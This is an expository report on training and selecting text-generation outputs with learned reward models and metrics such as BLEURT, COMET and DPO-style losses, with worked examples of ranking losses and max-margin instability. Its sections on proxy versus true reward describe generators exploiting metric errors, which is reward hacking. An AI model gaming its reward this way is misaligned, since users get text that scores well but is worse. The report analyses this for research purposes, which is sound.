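# Optimising a learned reward model over a fixed candidate set: over-optimisation and unstable ranking losses

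## Learned quality scores and what it means to optimise one

A machine translation system can produce many different translations of the same sentence, some better than others. Researchers have the system generate several candidates and score each with a neural network that predicts how human judges would rate it. They then either return the highest-scoring candidate or train the system to make high-scoring candidates more likely. The method also applies to summaries, answers to questions, program code and most other generated text. The outputs for one input are called the candidate set. A network that predicts human ratings is a learned metric, and any learned network becomes a reward model once somebody maximises its score.

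Optimising a learned quality score is useful only if quality rises with the score. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation systems on the learned metric BLEURT and asked whether the translations would change in meaningful ways or the systems would merely learn to get high scores with meaningless text.

### How a generator scores its own output

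A neural translation system writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the network takes the source sentence and the tokens written so far, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a special one that ends the output. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of the whole output. In logarithms the product becomes a sum. For a source X and an output Y of T tokens:

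log p(Y | X) = log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | y₁, X) + … + log p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, X)

No term in this sum can exceed zero, so adding a token can never raise the total, and the raw sum favours short outputs. Suppose a complete translation has six tokens, each with probability 0.5, and a truncated one has three tokens, each with probability 0.4. Their log-probabilities are −4.16 and −2.75, so the truncated translation scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.92, which reverses the order. This length-normalised log-probability is the model score. It measures how probable the output is, per token, under the generator's own distribution, and includes no outside judgement of quality.

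A system can produce outputs from these probabilities by search or by random sampling. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, say four. At each step it extends all four by every possible next token, scores the extensions and keeps the best four, until all four are complete. The result is a short ranked list, and the system normally shows the user the first item, the top candidate. Beam search does not examine every possible output, so it can miss the most probable one. The outputs it returns often differ by only a word or two because they extend the same partial output. Sampling picks each next token at random in proportion to its probability. Several runs give a more varied set than beam search, usually with more bad outputs.

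Ordinary training works token by token. At each position in a human translation from the training data, the procedure feeds the network the source and the human's preceding tokens, then adjusts the parameters to make the human's next token more probable. The loss, called negative log-likelihood, is the sum of −log p over the human's tokens, so it does not measure the quality of a complete translation that the system produces itself. If the human wrote "rejected", placing probability on "refused" raises the loss exactly as much as placing the same probability on "accepted", because both take it away from "rejected". The network also trains only on preceding tokens written by a human, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

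Shu and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in practice. They ranked the four best candidates from ordinarily trained German–English and Japanese–English systems by model score and by two quality metrics. Averaged over 10,000 random samples, the correlation between the model's ranking and the metrics' rankings was extremely low. The researchers concluded that there was a great deal of room for improvement, if improving the metric is worth doing. Some of the disagreement must come from the metrics, though, because they also correlated only weakly with each other, and four near-identical sentences are hard for any score to rank.

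### From counting words to predicting ratings

BLEU was the most popular automatic score for translations for nearly two decades after its introduction in 2002. It compares a system's translation with a human translation, called the reference. It calculates what fraction of the system's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, and lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference.

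Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday". The translation "The committee accepted the proposal on Monday" matches 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 runs of four, for a BLEU of 0.49. "On Monday the panel turned down the proposal" is correct, but it matches no triples and scores 0. People usually compute BLEU over whole documents, or smooth it for single sentences, which helps with the zeros but does not solve the problem. Shu and colleagues describe two weaknesses that earlier researchers had found. Shuffling the matching phrases into an odd order can leave the score similar, and where a phrase has no match in the reference, BLEU cannot distinguish a harmless paraphrase from an error that destroys the meaning. They also cite work on the 2019 round of an annual metrics contest, which found that almost every automatic metric had a zero or negative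 correlation with human judgement when only the few best systems were compared.

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, replaced the counting with a trained network. Their starting point was BERT, a language network that Google had already trained to fill in missing words. BLEURT feeds the reference and the system's translation into BERT together, takes the vector that BERT computes for the pair, and passes it through one linear layer:

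predicted rating = W · v + b

Here v is the vector, and W and b are learned weights. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights and all of BERT's parameters to minimise the squared difference between the predicted rating and the human rating.

Human ratings are scarce, however. The training set for the 2017 contest held 5,360 of them. So Sellam and colleagues added a training stage before the one on human ratings. They automatically damaged or paraphrased 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by masking words and having BERT fill the gaps, translating passages into another language and back, and dropping words at random. This gave about 6.5 million sentence pairs. The network trained on these pairs without human ratings, learning to predict nine signals that can be computed automatically, including BLEU, the probability that one sentence is a back-translation of the other, and whether one sentence entails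 or contradicts the other.

On the 2017 contest data, averaged over seven languages translated into English, BLEURT's agreement with human ratings was 0.625 by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Sentence-level BLEU reached 0.324. A version of BLEURT without the synthetic stage reached 0.598, so most of the gain over BLEU came from fine-tuning BERT on ratings. Sellam and colleagues valued the synthetic stage more for making the metric robust when ratings are few or come from a different kind of text. On the noisier 2018 data, BLEURT reached 0.356 and BLEU 0.228. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.625 means that the metric orders about four pairs in five as the humans did, and 0.356 means about two in three.

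Two features of BLEURT matter for optimisation. First, its score is the unbounded output of a linear layer, so a score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how other translations score. Shu and colleagues found a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.48 on ordinary system translations. Second, BLEURT needs a reference. References come with the training data but not with a sentence that a user has just typed, so a system in live use cannot simply return the candidate that BLEURT scores highest. It needs a metric that works without references or a substitute for the missing reference.

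### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that a procedure maximises. The true reward is the quality that people want, which researchers estimate with human raters, checkable answers, or a stronger reference model. BLEURT's agreement with human ratings measures how well the proxy tracks the true reward on the test translations, but optimisation changes which translations appear, so the agreement may not hold for the new ones.

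Suppose a metric scores 1,000 translations from 0 to 1. It matches the human rating exactly for 990 of them, all rated 0.8 or lower. The other ten contain an unusual surname, and the metric gives them 0.9 when they deserve 0.4. The average error is 0.005, which would pass any ordinary test. But when the translations are sorted by score, those ten come first. A generator trained on this score will learn to put unusual surnames into its output. A fault that affected one translation in a hundred will then affect most of them, with an error of 0.5 each time, even though the metric hasn't changed. Underrating a translation does less damage, because the translation just isn't chosen.

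Shu and colleagues constructed two translations that differed only in a basketball player's last name. BLEURT gave them markedly different scores, which they attributed to rare words, although a reader would find the translations about equally good. Sellam and colleagues had worried about a related problem they called quality drift. A metric trained on ratings of 2015 systems may fail to separate the best systems of 2019, because translations have improved. Optimising against a metric also causes drift, but faster, and it pushes translations towards whatever the metric overrates.

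Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In this report's terms, optimising the proxy reward weakens its correlation with the true reward, which was the reason for using it as a proxy.

### Learned metrics in 2025 and 2026

BLEURT is now six years old, and newer metrics have displaced it. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs the annual contest mentioned above, which tests metrics against new human ratings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic scorers over 16 language pairs but did not include BLEURT. WMT (2026) also left it out of the baselines planned for the following round, though it kept BLEU.

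Like BLEURT, the main learned metrics of this period are large pretrained networks fine-tuned on human ratings to output a number. COMET-22 builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT, and takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference as input. The related metric CometKiwi does not use the reference. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues describe Google's entry, MetricX-25. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, on ratings from the 2015 to 2023 contests. The version they used has 12 billion parameters, dozens of times as many as BERT.

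The other approach, unlike BLEURT, prompts a general-purpose language model to grade the translation, without training it on ratings. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes this approach as gaining ground in recent WMT contests, and the 2026 entry it presents is a prompt that asks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a score and no explanation. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human judgements of whole systems better than traditional neural metrics do.

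Which approach is better depends on the question. Lavie and colleagues measured agreement with human raters at two levels. The system level concerns which of two translation systems is better overall, and the segment level concerns which of two translations of the same passage is better. They also repeated the system-level test after removing translation systems that might have used a metric in their own training. These are some of their averages for the 14 language pairs with references:

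| Scorer | System level, all systems | System level, systems unlikely to have trained on a metric | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |

Choosing within a candidate set is a segment-level task, and at that level the prompted GPT-4.1 did worse than BLEU. It is surprising that BLEU did about as well as COMET-22, given the earlier evidence against it. Lavie and colleagues do not fully explain this, but they point to source texts chosen for difficulty, longer passages and a wider range of languages than in earlier years.

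Goodhart's law looks like part of the explanation. When the suspect systems are removed, COMET-22 rises by 0.06 to match BLEU, which hardly changes. COMET is a popular training target and BLEU no longer is. But the largest rise is for Sentinel-cand, a probe deliberately designed to score translations without seeing the source or the reference, which makes it an unlikely training target. Either the metrics that learn from ratings share errors, so that training on one also exploits the others, or the smaller group of systems is easier for them to rank. GPT-4.1 stays steady, but this does not prove that it can't be exploited, since few of these systems are likely to have trained against it.

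For the same reason, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking of entries to WMT's translation contest might favour systems that use a metric to choose among their own outputs. It said that a ranking by human judges would replace the automatic one.

Work on optimising learned scores has met two separate failures. One is over-optimisation, and the other is unstable training.

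## Building the candidate set and choosing a training loss

Users see only the top candidate, so training on a learned metric aims to maximise that candidate's reward. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, cannot optimise this aim directly, and researchers therefore minimise a substitute loss. These losses differ in how closely they match the aim, how much memory they use and how stable they make training.

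### A problem inside a problem

Shu and colleagues write the aim as two nested problems. Let θ be the generator's parameters, S(X, θ, N) the set of N candidates it produces for a source sentence X, and R the reward:

maximise R(Ŷ) over θ, where Ŷ is the candidate in S(X, θ, N) with the highest log p(Y | X)

The inner problem picks the top candidate. The outer problem adjusts the parameters so that whichever candidate comes top has a high reward.

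Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the objective. Here a tiny change usually leaves the same candidate on top, so the reward doesn't change. Suppose two candidates have model scores of −0.50 and −0.52 and rewards of 0.3 and 0.7. An update that raises the second score by 0.01 leaves the first candidate on top, and the reward stays at 0.3. An update that raises it by 0.03 swaps them, and the reward jumps to 0.7. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. BLEURT is a neural network with its own gradient, but that gradient can't be passed back to the generator's parameters because BLEURT takes a finished sentence as input. A small change in those parameters can make the word "refused" slightly more probable, but the finished sentence either contains the word or doesn't.

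The policy gradient method from reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward over everything the generator might write. The gradient of this objective is the average of R(Y) · ∇ log p(Y | X) over sampled outputs. The reward enters only as a weight, so the method doesn't need the reward's gradient. However, it improves the average output, while the user gets the top one.

The other way is to treat the problem as ranking. The parameters affect the reward by determining which outputs enter the set and which of them ranks first. Shu and colleagues assume that a small update changes only the order, so training can improve the top candidate's reward only by moving a higher-reward candidate from the existing set to the top. This assumption is reasonable for a single small step, but it can't hold over thousands of steps, because a successfully trained system writes different translations.

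### Three meanings of "fixed"

Researchers use the phrase "fixed candidate set" for three arrangements, including regenerated sets and frozen sets. A regenerated set stays fixed for one update. In Shu and colleagues' training, for example, beam search produces ten candidates for each sentence, the loss reorders them, and the next iteration runs beam search again with the new parameters. A frozen set stays the same throughout training because researchers generate and score all the candidates beforehand and reuse them.

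The third arrangement involves no training. The system generates N candidates for a user's input and returns one. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest proxy reward. MBR (minimum Bayes risk) decoding returns the candidate that scores best on average when the other candidates serve as references, so BLEURT can be used without a human reference. MBR takes a lot of computation, and *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) counts 1,024 comparisons per input for a set of 32. Selection can still over-optimise, although there is no training for it to destabilise.

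Candidate sets can be regenerated during training or kept frozen. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, compared the two on German–English translation, with BLEU as the reward and five candidates per sentence. The system they started from, trained in the ordinary way, scored 32.21 BLEU on the test set. Further training raised this to 32.85 with regenerated sets and 32.44 with frozen ones, so freezing the candidates lost nearly two-thirds of the gain. But training with frozen sets processed sentences 26 times as fast, because generating new translations token by token is much slower than rescoring old ones.

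Edunov and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to stale candidates. After even one update, the generator may already rank the old candidates correctly. It then learns nothing more from them, while making new mistakes that the old set does not contain.

Later work shows that candidates need not be regenerated at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), a loss on pairs of better and worse answers. They used one copy of the model to generate candidates while training another, and varied how many training updates passed before the generating copy was updated to match the trained one. For general instructions, they scored candidates with a reward model and evaluated the trained model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark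 on which GPT-4 judges the answers. For mathematics, a program checked the answers.

| Candidates come from | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Math500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| The original model (frozen) | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| A copy refreshed every 100 updates | not tested | 58.9 |
| A copy refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| The current model | 83.1 | 58.7 |

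The standard errors are about 1 to 1.6 points, so the last three mathematics figures are too close to tell apart. The small-update assumption seems to hold for dozens of updates, at least with this model and these learning rates, but it fails over a whole training run. The gap between frozen and fresh candidates is much larger on AlpacaEval than in mathematics, though part of it may reflect the GPT-4 judge's preferences.

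Frozen sets remain attractive when each candidate takes a lot of work to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks, where each candidate is a whole session. Its developers generated several sessions per task in advance, had a language model score them, and paired the two best with the two worst. This gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

### Beam search, sampling and the size of the set

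Edunov and colleagues also compared beam search with random sampling as a source of candidates, and beam search gave better validation scores at every set size they tried. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, also found beam search ahead of sampling, but the differences were small. Their method, SLiC, trains summarisation systems on frozen candidates. It improved the average score by 3.70% with candidates from beam search, by 3.51% with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens at each step, and by 3.26% with diverse beam search, which forces groups of candidates to differ.

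This is a little surprising, since more varied candidates ought to carry more information. A likely reason is that these systems also use beam search to produce their final output, so the training candidates are like those that will compete to be the output. Zhao and colleagues found slightly better results when the same procedure produced both the training candidates and the final output. Chat models usually sample their answers, and the methods for training them usually sample the candidates too.

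Beam search produces near-identical candidates, and a coarse reward may give them the same score. Shu and colleagues noticed that this often happened with smoothed BLEU, which left no difference in reward for the loss to use. The problem is smaller with BLEURT, which gives different scores to most sentences.

Set sizes vary widely. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled 100 candidates per sentence and removed duplicates. Their scores rose as the set grew to 100, but 200 brought no significant improvement. Edunov and colleagues used 16 in their main experiments to balance speed and accuracy. Shu and colleagues used ten, although their systems normally keep only four. Shen and colleagues also added the human reference to the set. Edunov and colleagues left it out because it can destabilise training.

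### The losses

In the formulas below, Y\* is the candidate with the highest reward, s(Y) is the generator's score for candidate Y, averaged over its tokens, and p̃(Y) is the candidate's probability, renormalised so that the N probabilities in the set sum to one. All the losses need the reward of every candidate, if only to find Y\*, but they differ in how many candidates the generator processes in the training pass. That pass keeps intermediate results in memory for each candidate, so memory runs out quickly when a large generator and a large metric share the same hardware.

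Sequence likelihood treats the best-reward candidate as if it were the human translation:

L = −log p̃(Y\*)

This loss raises the winner's share of the set's probability but ignores the size of the rewards, so it treats a candidate that narrowly loses the same as nonsense. Renormalising over the set requires scoring all N candidates. The unnormalised version, −log p(Y\*), requires scoring only the winner, but Shu and colleagues point out that training can reduce it just by sharpening all the probabilities, without reordering the candidates.

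The risk loss is the negative average reward within the set:

L = −Σ p̃(Y) · R(Y)

It also scores all N candidates. If R̄ is the average reward, increasing a candidate's log-probability changes R̄ at the rate p̃(Y) · (R(Y) − R̄). Training therefore pushes up the log-probability of candidates with above-average reward and pushes down that of candidates below the average, most strongly for probable candidates. Several good candidates can become more likely together, which makes sense when the best is only marginally better than the next.

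Shen and colleagues brought this loss from older statistical translation systems into neural ones. They raised each probability to a power α before renormalising, and the results depended heavily on α: a value of 0.1 made the translations much worse, while 0.005 improved them. If two translations have total log-probabilities of −10 and −30, the first is about 485 million times as probable as the second, so without α the second would have almost no effect on the loss. With α = 0.005, the ratio shrinks to 1.1. Dividing log-probabilities by length, as Edunov and colleagues do, also makes the weights more even. If both translations have 25 tokens, the ratio becomes 2.2.

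The margin losses compare candidates directly. The multi-margin loss compares the best-reward candidate with each of the others:

L = Σ max(0, m(Y) − s(Y\*) + s(Y)), summed over every Y except Y\*, with m(Y) = α · (R(Y\*) − R(Y))

Each term is zero once Y\* outscores the other candidate by the margin m(Y), which is larger for worse candidates. Here α is a scaling constant unrelated to Shen and colleagues' exponent. Computing the loss requires scoring all N candidates.

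The max-margin loss keeps only one of these terms, the one for Y′, the highest-scored competitor of Y\*:

L = max(0, m(Y′) − s(Y\*) + s(Y′))

Beam search has already ranked the candidates, so the training pass handles only two of them. Of all these losses, this one most directly reflects which candidate ranks first. But Shu and colleagues found it unstable with BLEURT and replaced the competing candidate with the one that has the lowest reward, which gives the contrastive-margin loss.

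A listwise ranking loss applies to the whole order. Sort the candidates by reward, from Y₁ as the best to Y_N as the worst. One common form is:

L = Σ max(0, (j − i) · λ − s(Yᵢ) + s(Yⱼ)), summed over all pairs with i < j

The loss requires a larger score gap between candidates that are further apart in the reward order, with λ as the minimum gap between neighbours. The generator scores N candidates, and the loss compares all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 120 for 16 candidates. Unlike the margin losses above, this form uses only the ranks, not the actual rewards.

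### When the average rises and the top candidate gets worse

The generator's ranking of the candidates can get worse as the risk loss falls, although this never happens in Shen and colleagues' own three-candidate illustration. For example, three candidates A, B and C might have renormalised probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, which gives an average reward of 0.415. If an update moves the probabilities to 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, the average rises to 0.492 because C, which has zero reward, has lost most of its probability. But B is now more probable than A, so the reward of the top candidate falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

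This update affects the losses differently. In the figures below, s is the log probability, α = 1 and λ = 0.1.

| Loss | Candidates scored | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | N | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Risk | N | −0.415 | −0.492 |
| Multi-margin | N | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Max-margin | 2 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Listwise ranking | N | 0 | 0.23 |

The update improves the sequence likelihood and risk losses but worsens the other three, because each of those contains a term that compares A with B.

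If training could set each candidate's probability separately, the risk loss would not produce such an update. Its gradient would push A up at a rate of 0.074 and B at only 0.030, so A's lead would grow. But the candidates' probabilities all depend on the same parameters. Suppose A and C share an unusual phrase that B lacks. Making the phrase less probable lowers C's probability, as intended, but it also holds back A's, and most of the freed probability goes to B. Candidates from beam search share most of their words, so such side effects must be common. Anyone training on the average reward should therefore also track the top candidate's reward, as Shu and colleagues did.

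### How the losses compared in practice

Risk did better than the margin losses in Edunov and colleagues' experiments, the opposite of what this example suggests. They trained the same German–English system with each loss, using 16 candidates and smoothed BLEU as the reward, and averaged five runs. Risk scored highest with 32.84 BLEU, followed by softmax-margin (32.71), sequence likelihood (32.68), multi-margin (32.59) and max-margin (32.55). Softmax-margin is sequence likelihood with extra weight on low-reward candidates. The best token-level baseline, which used label smoothing, reached 32.23. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the human's word to the rest of the vocabulary.

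The standard deviations across runs were 0.07 to 0.10, so risk's lead of 0.29 BLEU over max-margin is probably real, but it is small. Other decisions changed BLEU by at least as much. Regenerating the candidates added 0.41. Edunov and colleagues combined every sequence-level loss with the ordinary token-level loss, and leaving out the token-level loss lowered the risk loss's result by 0.40. Starting from a system trained without label smoothing reduced the gain from risk training from 0.64 to 0.33.

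All these gains are in BLEU, which was also the reward, so they don't show that readers would prefer the translations. Shen and colleagues also tested human preferences for their Chinese–English system, where risk training on BLEU raised the validation score from 30.70 to 37.34. Two evaluators compared 100 of its translations with those of the ordinary system, without knowing which was which. They preferred the risk-trained translation in about 54% of cases and the ordinary one in about 23%. The improvement is clear, but the baseline was weak by later standards.

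### SLiC, BRIO and LiPO

Work on summarisation and chat models used the same losses. Zhao and colleagues compared the four versions of SLiC on four summarisation datasets using ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a human summary much as BLEU does for translations. The best version draws two candidates at random and requires the better one to lead by a constant gap. It improved the average ROUGE score by 4.27%, compared with 3.63% for a version with a gap proportional to the reward difference, 3.49% for the listwise loss above, and 3.47% for the risk loss.

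Risk was the best loss in one comparison and the worst in the other. The comparisons differed in task, reward and model size, and SLiC used frozen candidates while Edunov and colleagues regenerated theirs, so no single cause stands out. In both comparisons, every sequence-level loss beat ordinary training by more than the losses differed from one another. Comparing two candidates at a time takes less memory, which is a good reason to prefer it when the results are this close.

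The listwise loss comes from *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to news summaries with ROUGE as the reward. *BRIO* gave this loss a weight of 100 and added it to the ordinary token-level loss. Without the token-level loss, the trained system could still rank summaries but could no longer write them. The combination raised ROUGE-1, the score for single words, from 44.29 to 47.78. Regenerating the candidates once and training further raised it to 48.01.

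BRIO also directly tests whether the generator's order has improved. A wider beam search finds more candidates, which helps only if the good ones get high model scores. As the beam grew from 4 to 100, the original system's ROUGE-1 fell from 44.29 to 42.79, while the BRIO system's rose from 47.78 to 48.23. The average rank correlation between model score and ROUGE within a system's own candidates was 0.05 for the original system and 0.18 for BRIO. That is a large relative improvement but still a weak correlation, so a ranking loss can evidently be useful without getting the order right.

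Liu and colleagues trained another version on BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors in a BERT-like network, and ROUGE improved almost as much. They take this as a sign that BRIO does not exploit the weaknesses of one metric. But both metrics measure similarity to the same human summary, so the result can't rule out weaknesses the two share.

For chat models, the usual starting point is DPO. It replaces the model score with the change in log-probability since training began:

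s(Y) = β · log( p(Y | X) / p₀(Y | X) )

Here p₀ is the original model and β a constant. For a better answer Y₁ and a worse answer Y₂, the loss is −log σ(s(Y₁) − s(Y₂)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This is a smooth version of a margin loss. But s can rank answers differently from the generator's own probabilities. Suppose the better answer starts with a log-probability of −20 and the worse one with −10, and training moves them to −19 and −12. The loss has fallen and s is now higher for the better answer, but the model is still about 1,100 times as likely to write the worse one.

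Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, extended DPO from pairs to lists. They sampled eight responses to each prompt in advance and had a reward model compare them all with one another. Then they trained a 770-million-parameter model on the results with seven different losses. The best was a weighted version of DPO. It sums the DPO loss over all pairs in the list and multiplies each term by

|Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/log(1 + rᵢ) − 1/log(1 + rⱼ)|

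where G grows with the quality of a response and r is its current rank by s. A pair gets a large weight if the two responses differ a lot in quality and one of them stands near the top. Search engines have long used this weighting, because a mistake in first place matters more to them than a mistake in seventh.

On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the weighted loss won 90.6% of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries, against 88.5% for unweighted DPO on all pairs. The judge was the same reward model that had labelled the training data. With PaLM 2, a separate language model, as the judge, the figures were 68.3% and 67.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The advantage still seems real, because human raters choosing between three systems picked the weighted loss in 40% of cases, unweighted DPO in 19% and a listwise variant of DPO in 16%, with ties making up the rest. Losses that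 fitted each response's quality separately, without comparing responses, did much worse on every measure.

Comparing all pairs may not be necessary. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) trained DPO on frozen lists of responses, paired in three ways. Pairing the best response with each of the others worked better than pairing it only with the worst. They attribute this to the worst response often being too easy to reject. Adding the remaining pairs brought no significant further gain.

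### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on translation mostly uses Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes as the basis of a growing number of systems with COMET or CometKiwi in the reward. GRPO samples a group of candidates from the current model or a very recent copy and gives each one an advantage:

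A(Y) = (R(Y) − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. For rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, the advantages are 0.89, 0.51 and −1.40. The method also limits how much one update can change the probability of any token. Most versions add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original one.

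GRPO is similar to the risk loss. Both raise or lower a candidate's probability depending on whether its reward is above or below the average of its set. The risk loss weights each candidate by its probability, whereas GRPO needs no explicit weight because sampling already makes probable outputs appear more often in the group. GRPO also has the weakness shown in the example with A, B and C, because it raises the average reward and contains no term for the top candidate. This matters less for a chat model that samples its answers than for a translation system that always returns its top candidate.

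*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents GRPO as a step beyond listwise ranking losses because it uses group statistics and needs no preference order. Work on ranking has also continued. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, reported that ranking several responses gave better results than existing baselines, and *GroupDPO* (2026) and *Beyond Pairs* (2026) found that groups of responses beat single pairs. DPO has also moved from fixed candidates to regenerated ones. In the recipe from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the current model writes several responses at each step, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair.

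With fresh candidates, the choice between GRPO and DPO may not matter much. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO reached 58.1% on Math500, level with DPO on regenerated pairs. On AlpacaEval it reached 75.2%, below the 83.1% for regenerated DPO but far above the 53.2% for frozen DPO. Edunov and colleagues' much older and smaller results support this, since regenerating the candidates gained more BLEU than replacing the worst sequence-level loss with the best.

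*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* brings MBR decoding into training by rewarding each candidate for agreeing with the rest of its group, so the trained model doesn't need to compare candidates at inference time. Its two versions scored 0.719 and 0.748 on COMET, compared with 0.711 for MBR decoding with 32 candidates.

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose candidates all get the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. Translation systems are prone to this because after ordinary training they are confident and their samples are similar. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a system for 1,600 languages, found that standard GRPO gave vanishing gradients when training started from such a model. It switched to the variant DAPO and kept a KL penalty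 to stop the model from drifting.

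## Why the max-margin loss becomes unstable when the best candidate ranks low

The max-margin loss raises the model score of the candidate with the highest reward and lowers the score of its highest-scored competitor. Shu and colleagues explain that the loss becomes unstable when the best-reward candidate has a low model score. The loss then lowers the top-scored candidate even if that candidate's reward is nearly the best in the set. The best-reward candidate's score is still too low to take its place, so a third candidate does, and its reward may be much lower.

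### Five candidates, update by update

Suppose beam search returns these five translations of a sentence:

| Candidate | Model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | −0.52 | 0.10 |
| C | −0.61 | 0.35 |
| D | −0.90 | 0.65 |
| E | −0.95 | −0.20 |

D is the best translation but ranks fourth. The system would output A, which is almost as good as D. B scores just below A but is a poor translation. In this example, the margin scale α is 1.2, and every update raises one score by 0.05 and lowers another by 0.05. Constant steps suit a margin loss because its gradient with respect to the two scores stays the same size until the loss reaches zero.

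D has to lead A by 1.2 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.06. It trails by 0.40, so the loss is 0.46, and the first update lowers A and raises D. This puts B on top. The second update lowers B, which puts A back, and so on:

| Update | Lowers | A | B | C | D | Top candidate | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.61 | −0.90 | A | 0.60 |
| 1 | A | −0.55 | −0.52 | −0.61 | −0.85 | B | 0.10 |
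| 2 | B | −0.55 | −0.57 | −0.61 | −0.80 | A | 0.60 |
| 3 | A | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.61 | −0.75 | B | 0.10 |
| 4 | B | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.61 | −0.70 | A | 0.60 |
| 5 | A | −0.65 | −0.62 | −0.61 | −0.65 | C | 0.35 |
| 6 | C | −0.65 | −0.62 | −0.66 | −0.60 | D | 0.65 |

A seventh update lowers B again, and the loss reaches zero with D 0.10 ahead of A. The system now outputs the best translation, a gain of 0.05, but twice during training its output was worse by 0.50. Stopping after the third update would leave the system worse than it was at the start.

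A lower learning rate doesn't prevent the instability. With steps of 0.01, the scores of A and B fall together, and the two keep alternating in first place while D's score rises. D's starting rank matters more. If B and D exchanged scores, the first update would move D above A.

The best candidate probably often starts with a low rank. If the model score were unrelated to the reward, the best of ten candidates would rank third or lower in 80% of sets, and the best of four would do so in 50%. Shu and colleagues' systems were close to this case, since the correlation between the rankings by model score and by reward was extremely low. A larger set is likely to contain a better best candidate, but it also makes this failure more likely.

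In a real network, the swings may not settle after seven updates. The candidates' scores all depend on the same parameters, so lowering A's score also changes the scores of B, C and D, as do updates on every other sentence in the training data. Beam search then regenerates the set and may add a new candidate just behind the leader, so the loss can keep replacing one leader with another.

On the same five candidates, the probability-weighted average reward is about 0.315, so the risk loss raises A, C and D and lowers B and E. It raises A slightly faster than D, at rates of 0.068 and 0.054, because A is more probable. The output stays A, whose reward is 0.05 below D's, and never switches to B. The multi-margin loss lowers A, B, C and E together, so those four keep their order, and D passes A at the fifth update even if D rises by only 0.05 each time. Both losses avoid the swings here, but they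 have to keep all N candidates in memory during the training pass.

### The contrastive-margin loss

Shu and colleagues' own remedy still needs only two candidates in that pass. Their contrastive-margin loss replaces the highest-scored competitor with the worst-reward candidate, Y⁻:

L = max(0, α · (R(Y\*) − R(Y⁻)) − s(Y\*) + s(Y⁻))

With ten candidates, as in their experiments, the risk loss would store about five times as many intermediate results. A larger N slows beam search and scoring but uses hardly any more training memory, because the metric can score the candidates without storing anything for the gradient.

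In the example, the contrastive-margin loss raises D's score and lowers E's. D ties with A at the eighth update and passes it at the ninth, and the loss reaches zero at the tenth. The output changes only once, from A to D, which is an improvement. Max-margin got D to the top sooner, in six updates, because it also lowered the scores of the leading candidates, whereas half of each contrastive-margin update goes to lowering E, which was already last.

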